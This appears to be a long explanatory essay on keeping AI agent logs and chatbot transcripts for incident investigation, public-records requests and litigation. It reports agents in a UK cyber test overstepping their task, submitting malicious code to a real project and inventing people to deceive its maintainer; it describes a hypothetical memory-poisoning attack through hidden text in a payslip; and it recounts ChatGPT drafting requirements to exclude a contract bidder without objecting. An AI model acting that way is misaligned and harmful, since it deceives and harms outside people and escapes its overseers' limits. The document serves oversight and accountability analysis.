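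Some causes of an incident can't be found in any transcript. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. The paper therefore asks developers to keep a change log for every model version, covering training data, feedback and scaffolding. Investigators who want to rerun an incident also need the same model version with the same settings. If the provider has withdrawn the model, an agency can't rerun the renewal even with a perfect log.

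### A default period that can be extended

Ezell and colleagues don't say how long complete logs should initially be kept, but they recommend practices similar to Anthropic's. In 2025, Anthropic's retention periods were 30 days normally and up to two years for detected violations of its usage policies. A published incident report could contain redacted extracts from the logs, and only investigators could ask for the rest.

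The weakness is that somebody has to suspect a problem before the initial period ends. A provider's automatic filters can detect misuse, but they are unlikely to notice that a family has a cousin with a similar name. The paper's other proposal handles this better. Developers and deployers could keep logs for longer from the start wherever incidents are more likely or would be more severe, even if nobody has reported one. Its examples include agents that help with financial decisions or can spend from a user's account, and an agent that can stop a family's food money surely belongs with them.

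People also find many problems that software misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were technical failures, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a benefits office would catch its own mistakes. Still, it suggests that an office shouldn't base its retention period on how quickly its automated monitoring detects problems.

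Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention. They suggest that strict rules on which customers are eligible could at least reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. This argument is fairly narrow because such rules can exclude dishonest customers but not prevent honest mistakes. A benefits office would pass any reasonable check, and its agent could still read the wrong wage record.

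The office's own log would contain most of what an investigator of that error needs. But it wouldn't include any reasoning that the provider never released in readable form, and the investigator couldn't learn from it that the same bad match was happening in forty other offices that use the same model.

### Following the whole sequence

Ezell and colleagues mostly had accidents and malfunctions in mind. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what an investigator needs when somebody attacks an agent. They argue that an investigator should describe an incident as a *trajectory*, the sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and changes to other systems that led to the harm. A single prompt and answer may be enough to explain a chatbot's failure, but an agent's steps need to be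 read in order because each one might look harmless on its own.

Their list of things to record is longer than most logging advice:

| Material | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| Context | All the text available to the model at each step, because an attacker's text may exist only while the agent is running |
| Runtime trace | Messages, reasoning text, tool calls with their arguments, and the responses |
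| Memory | Everything the agent read from or wrote to it |
| Outside data | Where each item came from and its version, or a full copy if it has no version number |
| Autonomy | How freely the agent could act by design, and how freely it did act |
| Delegation | Who or what started the task, and whose identity and permissions the agent used |

The two entries on autonomy can easily differ. An office might design its renewals so that a caseworker approves every suspension, then switch off the approval step to clear a backlog. The design documents would still describe the approval step, and investigators could tell only from the log whether a caseworker approved a suspension on 1 March.

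Recording version numbers can reduce how much the office has to keep. If the agent consults a two-thousand-page benefits manual, the log can record which edition it used instead of the full text. But the office would need a full copy of anything the agent can rewrite, including its memory.

The request to record authentication tokens, the digital keys that let an agent into other systems, seems less wise. An investigator needs to know which account made each tool call, but attackers would want to steal a log full of working keys. Recording an identifier for each key would probably be enough. The paper recommends tamper-resistant storage because a compromised agent might alter its own log. It also warns that an attacker might provoke an incident so that the official report discloses confidential material. It therefore separates the evidence an organisation stores from the smaller part it reports,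 but does not say where to draw the line.

Pustozerova and colleagues also explain that six months, the European minimum retention period, may be too short because an attacker can compromise an agent gradually, and the log of the first step may expire before anyone recognises the last step.

Suppose that in January someone uploads a payslip with hidden text that makes the agent save a note in its long-term memory saying that a certain employer's documents need no further checks. Nothing happens until September, when the agent accepts a series of false payslips from that employer. The September logs show that the agent relied on the note, but the log showing where the note came from expired in July. The office therefore knows the note is false but not who planted it or what else they planted.

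A record of every change to the agent's memory would solve much of this problem and be far smaller than the full transcripts. It would have to last as long as the memory, since a note can influence decisions for as long as the agent can read it. The office would still want the January payslip, because the note alone wouldn't show the hidden text.

### Several agents

Incidents are harder to investigate when agents pass work to each other. Suppose the renewal agent asks a contractor's agent to match the wage record to the claimant. The contractor's agent replies that the match is 70% likely, but the software connecting the two agents passes on only the word "match". Neither agent's log reveals the error on its own, because the contractor's agent was properly cautious and the office's agent acted reasonably on what it received. An investigator has to compare the two logs, and preferably the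 connecting software's log as well, to find the error.

As Sidhu and colleagues point out, signs of an incident may be scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and the developers who build on a model, and none of them can see everything. The memory systems that agents use may not preserve enough to trace an incident. Pustozerova and colleagues add that the computers involved may keep slightly different time, and that nobody yet knows how long before and after an event an organisation should log. A shared case number would help, unless the contractor had deleted its half of the records after 30 days.

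Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The answer affects what an agency keeps. If the office runs 100,000 renewals a year and one in five hundred goes wrong, 200 households have the same problem. An office that treats the first complaint as a single incident will extend the retention period for one transcript, while an office that treats it as a possible sign of a wider fault will stop deleting all the transcripts that might show the same loose search.

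The wider approach is worse for privacy, because most of those 100,000 households have nothing to do with the error. Sidhu and colleagues want logs detailed enough to trace an incident, but also want organisations to collect as little sensitive data as possible, and they concede that these principles conflict. They recommend replacing names with codes where feasible, but this only partly solves the problem.

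### The legal minimums

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to keep agents' logs. The duty covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Pustozerova and colleagues note that none of the three articles specifies log fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation.

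Organisations don't have to comply with these articles yet. Amendments in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, providers have had to report serious incidents under Article 73 since 2 August 2026. On paper, then, a provider of an Annex III system might have to explain an incident that happened in the 16 months before the Act required anyone to keep the logs.

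Sidhu and colleagues give the reporting deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. A provider that has to start collecting evidence after the incident will struggle to meet them.

Article 73 also covers only harm that has already happened. If a European office wrongly stopped a household's benefits, the provider might have to report it as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. If a caseworker noticed the cousin's name and cancelled the suspension in time, nobody would have to report anything, even though the transcript would be just as useful for finding the fault.

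The six-month minimum fits reasonably well with the European privacy rules, because an office can point to a legal duty to keep its logs for that long. If it wants to keep them longer, it needs another justification. The possibility of a gradual attack is a fairly weak one when nobody has any reason to suspect an attack. Allowing people time to appeal, or investigating a known weakness in the agent's memory, would be a stronger reason.

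In the United States, the nearest federal equivalent concerns cybersecurity. In 2021 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies, in memo M-21-31, to keep most event logs for 12 months in storage that staff can search immediately and for another 18 months in slower storage. The total of 30 months is five times the European minimum. The memo covers logs of networks, accounts, operating systems and cloud services. That could include the agent's login and its connection to the wage database, but the memo was probably not written with prompts or reasoning traces in mind. It also applies to federal agencies, not the state offices that run SNAP, and an agency should confirm that the 2021 periods still apply before relying on them.

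### An investigation in the United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models before and after their release, has since had to investigate an incident of its own, and it learned much of what happened from stored transcripts. In July 2026 it was giving agents a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

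AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

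AISI discovered the behaviour through network monitoring rather than by reading transcripts. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, the monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then looked at what the agent had been doing and quickly found the malicious code. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, AISI used software to search the transcripts of every run, and experts read through them to see whether anything similar had happened elsewhere.

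In some runs AISI had set up the prompt wrongly, so the agent had reason to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt was at most part of the cause. An investigator who had only the worst transcript, and so couldn't compare runs, might have blamed the prompt.

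In October AISI (2026) published a second account, of why the model had behaved this way. For that investigation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) built simulated copies of the original test and ran models in them. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

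The mismatch between the model's answers and its attacks is evidence against the most reassuring explanation, that the agent attacked only because it believed the maintainer was fictional. The July transcripts could hardly have revealed this mismatch, because the researchers found it by questioning the model afterwards.

The reruns were also simulations, so any suspicion of this in the model's reasoning was correct, whatever its grounds. They are good evidence of how the model tends to behave in such a situation, but they can't show what led to each action in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since an agent that can reach that conclusion on poor grounds could also do so during real work.

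Stored transcripts also let a second team check the first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine Mythos 5 runs in which the model exceeded its task. Anthropic made the model and has an interest in the conclusions, but AISI investigated the same incident independently and published its findings the same day.

### What the full transcript added

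The incident offers a fair test of how much an investigator needs to keep. AISI did not sort its findings by the evidence behind them, but the accounts give a reasonable idea of what each one required:

| Finding | Material it probably needed |
|---|---|
| Data was leaving through Tor | Network monitoring alone |
| An agent submitted malicious code and used false identities | Tool calls, including their contents |
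| Later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left for them | Tool calls and results from several runs |
| The faulty prompt could not explain everything | Prompts and actions from many runs |
| An agent considered adopting a new identity after people challenged it | Reasoning trace |
| Mythos 5 often treated its targets as simulated | Reasoning trace |
| Mythos 5 often attacked even where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people | Reruns based on the original set-up, with access to the model |

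An action log would have been enough to establish what the agents did and to whom, but only if it included the contents of each action. The cautious logging that Canada's government recommends normally leaves out parameter values. It might have shown that an agent used a code-sharing website several times, but not that the code was malicious or that the people praising it did not exist.

The reasoning traces revealed an option that the agent had considered and gave the investigators a theory to test, that the agent believed its targets were part of the exercise. In August AISI still couldn't say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, and called the picture so far "mixed". A trace may not fully reflect what actually produced an action, but the traces were useful here even if they were misleading, because they led to the reruns.

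The action log would matter most to the household with the cousin. The wage query and its answer would prove that the money belonged to someone else, so the household could get its benefits back without anyone reading the trace. The trace would matter more to the office, which has to decide whether to fix the search or the way the agent compares names. Since the provider may release only a summary of the trace or an empty field, the office might have to find the fault by rerunning the case, as AISI did. It would need the original prompt, instructions and retrieved documents to do that.

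The July incident supports keeping full transcripts more strongly than it supports keeping them for a long time. The earliest misconduct was three days old when the alarm sounded, so logs kept for 30 days would have covered everything AISI needed to reconstruct it. Older transcripts became useful when AISI began checking whether it had missed similar cases. By August it had scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past tests, containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

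Anthropic did the same on a much larger scale after four incidents in which a misconfigured test connected Claude to the open internet. It searched its stored transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the search flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. A company that had deleted its old transcripts could not have offered that reassurance, although the reassurance depends on how reliably one Claude model can spot misconduct by another.

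These searches are the best argument for keeping transcripts beyond a few months, but they are an imperfect model for a benefits office, because test runs contain fairly little about private individuals, while 100,000 renewals contain the incomes and family circumstances of 100,000 households. The office could still copy the first stage of Anthropic's method, because searching for wage lookups that returned a name other than the claimant's requires only the tool calls and results. It would then need to open full transcripts only for the suspicious cases, provided it still had them.

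Who can read the evidence can matter as much as how long it is kept. AISI investigated its own test, and in August it planned to have METR, which evaluates AI models, review the incident independently.

Ezell and colleagues see a problem with internal company investigations, because developers hold the fullest logs of their own agents' failures and have little incentive to share some of what they find. A household would face the same problem if the benefits office investigated its own agent and released only the conclusions.

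## What released transcripts have shown and what agencies withhold

A few journalists have used public records requests to obtain enough transcripts to compare what officials typed into a chatbot with what they later signed or published. If the final documents contained everything worth knowing, the public would lose very little when transcripts were deleted.

### Thousands of pages from two cities

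In 2025 two public broadcasters in Washington State, Cascade PBS and KNKX, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs. Washington treats anything an agency creates in public business as a record. Everett and Bellingham replied fastest and most fully, releasing thousands of pages from nearly every department. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes most of the chats as mundane. Employees asked for help debugging code, formatting spreadsheets, softening the tone of emails and, in one case, declining a birthday invitation.

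The logs also showed that ChatGPT had written all or part of some of the cities' letters. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, signed a letter supporting a Native American nation's application for a state grant. Lund's assistant had asked ChatGPT to write it, and about half the sentences in the final version fully or partly matched the chatbot's. Everett's mayor sent a member of Congress a letter about police drones. ChatGPT had written all of that letter from a three-sentence prompt, and neither mayor's letter mentioned AI.

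AI authorship may not matter much when an official reads the draft before signing, as Lund does, since mayors have always signed letters that assistants wrote. It matters more when readers take a document as a sign that somebody thought about the question. In a second article, *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (2025), Sanford describes a Bellingham resident who complained about unploughed roads. The city's reply was ChatGPT's text with four words added, and the resident wondered whether anybody had seriously considered the complaint. In Everett, an employee applying for $7 million in federal housing money had ChatGPT write more than 20 letters of support for other organisations to sign. The application included 23 letters, almost all identical to the chatbot's versions. The signatories presumably agreed with what they signed, but a federal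 official would have learned less from these letters than from 23 written independently.

Some of the logs made the cities look better. ChatGPT's output included false passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and a citation to a state law that doesn't exist. Its summary of 29 public comments on Everett's development plan described significant concern about rapid growth. The employee checked the comments, found them broadly in favour of more housing and corrected the chatbot. The council later approved plan updates containing long passages of ChatGPT's text, and the published documents appear to contain no factual errors. Both mayors say that staff review whatever the AI writes, and the logs are the main evidence that this often happened.

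### Requirements written to exclude a bidder

The most serious exchange concerned Bellingham's purchase of new software for its utility bills. State law generally requires cities to invite competing bids. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to 'exclude' vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that the employee running the purchase asked ChatGPT for requirements that would "favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City", both likely bidders. The employee later asked it to tailor another requirement to exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT did both without objecting.

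Three of the resulting requirements went into the city's final document word for word. Thirteen companies bid, and the employee sat on the committee that scored them. VertexOne won with a proposal of about $2.5 million over five years, and Origin came second at $1.45 million.

Nobody could have worked this out from the final document, which listed 350 requirements. One ruled out software that depends on another company's platform for its main functions, and a city might have good reasons to require that. Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specialises in procurement fraud, told KNKX that deliberate bias of this kind is hard to prove and usually comes to light through a whistleblower. Reporters found it in Bellingham through a general request for chat logs.

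The same logs contain the employee's best defence. Staff from three departments had already watched demonstrations by several vendors, and VertexOne was "by far everyone's strong preference", according to an e-mail that the employee gave to ChatGPT. Nothing in the logs suggests a financial motive. The logs are strong evidence of what the employee was trying to do but weak evidence that it changed the result, because VertexOne might well have won under neutral requirements.

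After the broadcasters asked about the exchange in December 2025, the city brought in an independent investigator. Lund expected the inquiry to finish in early 2026, but the city does not appear to have published an outcome.

### One city manager's complete history

In autumn 2026 the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions that officials had used in writing laws. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) reports that some governments refused, many were still searching, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, sent an export of his whole ChatGPT account, which held 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

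In December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT a set of data-centre rules that another Georgia county had proposed and asked for a Kingsland version. ChatGPT produced a draft in less than a minute. Within three months the council passed the ordinance 3–0, and ChatGPT had written and edited most of it. Before the vote, one council member praised the work and admitted not knowing who had put it together, which the text of the ordinance would not have shown.

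Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) contrasts this claim with the ChatGPT sessions, some of which lasted only three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda. But session length measures only time spent with the chatbot, and Spell could have spent an afternoon reviewing the print-out. An anti-discrimination policy is better evidence against Spell's claim. ChatGPT produced it from a single prompt, and the city passed it four days later with only the contact details changed. Even so, a careful reader could have found nothing else to correct, and a log can't show whether anyone read the text.

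Spell's most quoted request was to reword an e-mail. According to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), Spell made it after the city had passed the data-centre ordinance without a public hearing. The request shows that Spell thought the draft sounded like an admission, which a reader of the reworded version could not have known. It doesn't prove that Kingsland broke the law, which depends on what hearings the law required.

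In 2025 New Scientist used Britain's Freedom of Information Act to obtain ChatGPT logs from Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. DevX's *FOI Extends to Chatbot Conversations* quotes a statement that the request "set a precedent". It did so only loosely, because one department's decision to release a minister's logs doesn't oblige other departments to do the same.

### Who has refused, and why

Media lawyer Steve Zansberg reviewed releases and refusals in an article that the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition republished in September 2026. He notes that the Texas Department of Transportation released many ChatGPT conversations in 2025. The legal group Democracy Forward asked the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) for the prompts and responses they used in making policy, and both refused.

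Two state-level disputes have produced rulings. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026) covers a request by the broadcaster WITF to more than two dozen state agencies. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) decided a dispute over the ChatGPT histories of the Louisville mayor's office.

| Who refused | Ground cited | What happened next |
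|---|---|---|
| HUD | Deliberative-process privilege, under Exemption 5 of the federal Freedom of Information Act | No published ruling as of September 2026 |
| DOGE | Zansberg reports none | No published ruling as of September 2026 |
| Colorado Springs, for its mayor's chats | Work product assembled for elected officials; deliberative process | No published ruling as of September 2026 |
| Pennsylvania governor's office | Personal notes and working papers; internal deliberations before a decision | The state's Office of Open Records largely agreed |
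| Louisville | Notes and preliminary drafts | The Attorney General agreed |

When Zansberg wrote, no court had published a decision applying the federal act or a state equivalent to officials' conversations with chatbots. The two rulings in the table come from administrative offices, and the Kentucky office told the parties they could take the dispute to court. In a summary that Reason published, Zansberg concludes that existing legal principles strongly favour disclosure where the chats relate to official functions. He expects poor retention, high costs and claims of privilege to shape the disputes in practice.

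Pennsylvania released one log, in which an unnamed employee asked ChatGPT to summarise an article on reforming land-use rules and then asked how other states had fared. The governor's later housing plan used similar language about restrictive zoning and parking requirements. The administration said the summary "did not meaningfully influence decision-making". Housing advocates often propose the same reforms, so the log doesn't show whether the summary influenced the plan. Bellingham's logs were much more informative because the wording matched exactly and the employee had stated a purpose.

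### Whether the exemption fits a conversation with a machine

The deliberative-process exemption protects officials' discussions before a decision. In federal law it comes from Exemption 5, which covers memorandums and letters within or between agencies that someone suing the agency could not normally obtain. The document must be internal, *predecisional* (created before the decision it concerns) and *deliberative* (part of weighing what to do). Agencies may still release such material, and since 2016 they have had to foresee some harm from its release in order to withhold it.

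The exemption is meant to encourage candour. Officials who expect to read their half-formed opinions in a newspaper may stop offering them, and decisions may get worse. The same reasoning applies to a chat with a language model, because the employee typing the prompts has a career to worry about. A Bellingham employee, for example, told ChatGPT about having trouble convincing the city to fund climate action, and asked what to do. This is the sort of remark the exemption exists to protect, and publishing it would be as awkward as publishing the same message to a colleague.

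It is harder to say whether the exchange is internal, because a commercial chatbot runs on another company's computers. The requester in Louisville argued that prompts are conversations with an outside entity. The Kentucky Attorney General answered that the logs document the city's use of a software tool. That seems right, since otherwise a memo would lose its protection whenever an official wrote it in an online word processor.

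Zansberg points out that courts first ask whether something is a record and only then whether the government has shown that an exemption covers it. An agency can argue that a chat sat on the vendor's platform and never belonged to the agency, and in the alternative that the chat is exempt as the agency's own internal deliberation, but each argument weakens the other.

Comparing the deliberative process privilege with other privileges doesn't help much. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* recounts that the judge in *Heppner* rejected a defendant's claim of attorney-client privilege because Claude is not an attorney, but the deliberative process privilege doesn't depend on talking to a member of any profession.

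Some chats happen too late to be predecisional. Spell asked for the reworded e-mail after the council had voted, so the request could hardly have been part of deciding whether to pass the ordinance. A city might argue that the relevant decision was what to put in the e-mail, but that reasoning would make almost anything an official writes predecisional, because a later message or version usually follows.

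The outputs are the most disputed part. Kentucky's exemption is broader than the federal one because it covers preliminary drafts and notes even if they contain no deliberation. The Attorney General treated Louisville's prompts as notes, like an official's handwritten outlines, and treated the outputs as drafts because city policy requires a person to review all AI material. The Attorney General added in a footnote that an output could record final action in other circumstances.

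Brummett (2026), in *"Preliminary" by Policy?*, considers the decision sound and advises agencies that want to limit disclosure to require human review and define AI use as help with drafting. Brummett adds that such a policy probably wouldn't decide a case by itself, and it shouldn't. Louisville's written rule shows only what employees are supposed to do, and in Kingsland, according to the logs, a policy went from chatbot to council almost unchanged. Under the Kentucky reasoning, a review rule in Kingsland would have made that output a draft too. The city would then have been withholding text it had already published, concealing only who wrote it.

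A requester can't easily challenge an agency's decision to withhold a draft, because proving that the final version matches the draft requires having the draft. A judge who read the withheld material in private could compare them. If they match, the case for protecting the AI's output is very weak, though the prompts may still contain opinions worth protecting.

The Kentucky decision also repeats an older statement that officials may destroy preliminary notes or keep them "at will". If agencies treat an exemption from disclosure as permission to delete, they could delete a chat before a court decides whether the exemption was valid.

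Everett and Bellingham took a more selective approach. Sanford reports that records officers blacked out personnel information, details of an open police investigation and computer code for tracking homeless encampments, then released the rest. Washington also has a deliberative exemption, as Brummett notes, so the cities could have tried to withhold more. A blanket refusal is hard to justify for logs that contain spreadsheet formulas as well as an official's candid opinions.

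### A sample that journalists chose

These releases are weak evidence of how common any of this is. Hsieh was looking for chatbot use in lawmaking, and Sanford focused on two cities because they gave the best responses. Only one of more than 120 governments produced a complete export, so we can't tell whether Spell is typical. A manager who releases everything may have less to hide than one who refuses, or may have had less legal advice.

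The logs also have gaps that nobody can measure. The request to Everett and Bellingham produced no chats from elected officials. Lund had used both ChatGPT and Claude as mayor, but told Sanford that she hadn't been logged in, so the chats weren't saved. She called the work "transitory" and now makes sure to log in. Several employees' logs end with a question about how to export a ChatGPT history, which suggests that they were collecting their own records and that it would have been hard to detect if anyone left out an embarrassing session.

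Publicity may make later releases less revealing. Choi reports that at least one California city has received a request for "generative AI records", and advises agencies to be cautious about using AI for sensitive or high-profile messages. Some officials will follow that advice and write the messages themselves. Others could log out before using AI. Future logs might then show less questionable conduct than Bellingham's even if officials behaved no better.

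All these cases also involve a person typing into a chatbot. They are good evidence that a prompt can reveal a purpose missing from the final document, but an agent that starts its own runs may leave no such prompt.

### From city hall to the benefits agent

In the renewal, the agent's standing instructions are the closest equivalent to the Bellingham prompts. If an official had told the agent to accept approximate name matches, that one sentence could affect every household, yet it would not appear in any of the letters. The public might therefore learn more from a single page of instructions than from thousands of pages of Everett's chats. The agency would struggle to call the instructions predecisional once the agent was using them, because they would be the rules the agent applied. The chats in which officials drafted those instructions are a better fit for the exemption.

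The reasoning trace looks deliberative because it predates the suspension and weighs the evidence, but disclosing it wouldn't threaten any official's candour. The Kentucky argument about drafts doesn't work either, since the agent stops payments without anyone reviewing its output. If the agency added a caseworker's approval, as Oklahoma's standard requires, it could claim that everything before the approval was only a draft. This would better protect the household, but the public might see less. That would be a bad tradeoff if the caseworker approved every case without reading it, and the approval times in the log could help show whether this was happening.

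Federal law already keeps SNAP case files from reporters, and removing names leaves people identifiable. But a table giving only the month of each wage query, whether the returned name matched the claimant's, and whether payment stopped could reveal the loose search without describing any household. The agency might reply that it has no duty to create a new document for a requester, but that argument would be much weaker if its agent's software already stored those three items as separate fields.

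## What litigation requires parties to preserve

Once a lawsuit is likely, an official can no longer destroy notes at will, even if a public-records law allows it. Even routine deletion can then lead to penalties, which in federal courts come from Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

### Five questions for the judge

Rule 37(e) doesn't create the duty to preserve. As the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains, it leaves in place a duty that judges had already developed, and lists what a court must find before it penalises a party for losing electronic information. In practice a judge has up to five questions to answer:

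| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did the party have a duty to keep the material when it disappeared? | No penalty |
| Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps? | No penalty |
| Is it impossible to restore or replace? | No penalty, because the other side can get the same information elsewhere |
| Did the loss harm the other side's case? | No measures to cure the harm |
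| Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the material? | No severe sanctions |

The duty to preserve begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation, which may be long before anyone files a complaint. *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a survey of the cases by the law firm Kilpatrick, lists triggers including subpoenas, formal investigation orders and a company's realisation that somebody may have a claim against it.

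"Reasonable steps" don't have to be perfect, according to committee notes discussed in JD Supra's *The Rules of Preservation*. The New York Times lost some logs by mistake after its lawyers ordered a hold on them. The logs came from ChatExplorer, an internal tool that sends staff prompts to OpenAI's models. The employee who carried out the hold believed that the system already kept the logs for a year, but it kept them for 90 days. The court didn't have to decide whether the mistake was reasonable, because it found that the logs weren't relevant to the case.

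If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". In one case, a court barred a publisher from using any evidence derived from the lost data. Lawyers disagree about how much harm the other side must show. The ChatExplorer ruling relied on a decision that required proof that the missing material would have supported the complaining party's claim. Other judges have accepted evidence that plausibly suggests it could have. A household that never saw the agent's reasoning trace could hardly prove that the trace would have supported its claim, but it might meet the looser standard.

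A judge can impose the severe sanctions only after finding intent. The judge can then presume that the missing material was unfavourable to the party that deleted it, tell the jury to presume so, dismiss the case or enter judgment against that party. Before December 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed the presumption for negligence alone. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal Judicature, notes that the amended rule ended this for electronic information but not for physical evidence. In some courts, an agency that carelessly loses a signed paper form could therefore face a harsher penalty than one that carelessly loses the whole transcript of an agent's run.

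### The same deletion on two different dates

Suppose a benefits office deletes its agent logs after 90 days, and its agent suspended a household's payments on 1 March. The log is due to be deleted on 30 May. If the household first threatens to sue in June, the office has broken no duty to preserve evidence, because a party can be penalised only for destroying what it had a duty to keep. If the household threatens to sue on 20 May, the office has ten days to exempt the log from deletion, and letting the software delete it would be a failure to preserve evidence.

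Routine deletion used to be a stronger defence. The 2006 version of the rule, which e-Discovery Team reproduces, protected parties that lost data through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system, except in exceptional circumstances. The 2015 version dropped that wording. Routine operation still helps to show that nobody intended to hide anything, but an organisation that anticipates a lawsuit has to stop routinely deleting relevant material.

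It is less clear whether an office already has a duty to preserve records when it expects some households to sue but doesn't know which. A general expectation is probably not enough, since otherwise every large agency would be under a permanent litigation hold. But once an audit finds that a fault wrongly stopped payments to 200 households, the office knows roughly who has a claim and why, and it would be risky to wait for the first letter from a lawyer before preserving the records.

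A deletion that Rule 37(e) permits can still break another law. The Medicaid rule on case records, for instance, would require the office to keep the evidence behind the suspension for years, even if no one sued.

### The order to stop deleting ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train AI models and that ChatGPT reproduced them for users, so users' conversations were possible evidence. Other news publishers brought similar cases, and the court in Manhattan combined the cases. District Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes about evidence.

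The publishers complained in January 2025 that OpenAI was still deleting conversations. Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked why OpenAI couldn't separate or anonymise the conversations users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still hadn't said whether it would set those conversations aside without an order, and the publishers had given Wang reason to think the number of deleted conversations was significant.

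Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate, from then on, all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Law360's *OpenAI* (2025) reports that OpenAI called the order an "unprecedented" privacy violation in a filing and asked Stein to reconsider.

In June, Stein refused to narrow the order to preserve user data. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some may, but people also delete chats about illnesses, divorces and job searches. A better reason for the order is that nobody knew whether the deleted chats resembled the remaining ones, so a sample of only the remaining chats could have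 misled both sides.

The continuing duty lasted a little over four months, ending as of 26 September under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the parties agreed to in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to go on preserving chats from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had identified, wherever the users were. The parties' ordinary duties under Rule 37(e) continued.

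### From preserving logs to handing them over

Preserving material only means not deleting it. Giving it to the other side is the next stage, called *production*. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. The publishers accepted that as a first step, but OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

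According to News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' later motion for sanctions, the first version they received, in December 2025, contained over 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions the following month. Experiments with medical records and chats have found that removing names often leaves people identifiable, but OpenAI's first attempt shows that heavier redaction can make the data useless as evidence.

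In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they dated from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. Wang postponed a decision on sanctions.

The publishers filed their full motion on 9 July. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, kept deleting after Wang's order, and falsely told the court that it couldn't search its logs for their articles. By their account, OpenAI let about 5% of the chosen sample disappear before producing it and replaced those chats with others. It replaced another 731,402 chats because of a processing error. The publishers count these as a further 5% of the sample, but they are closer to 3.7%.

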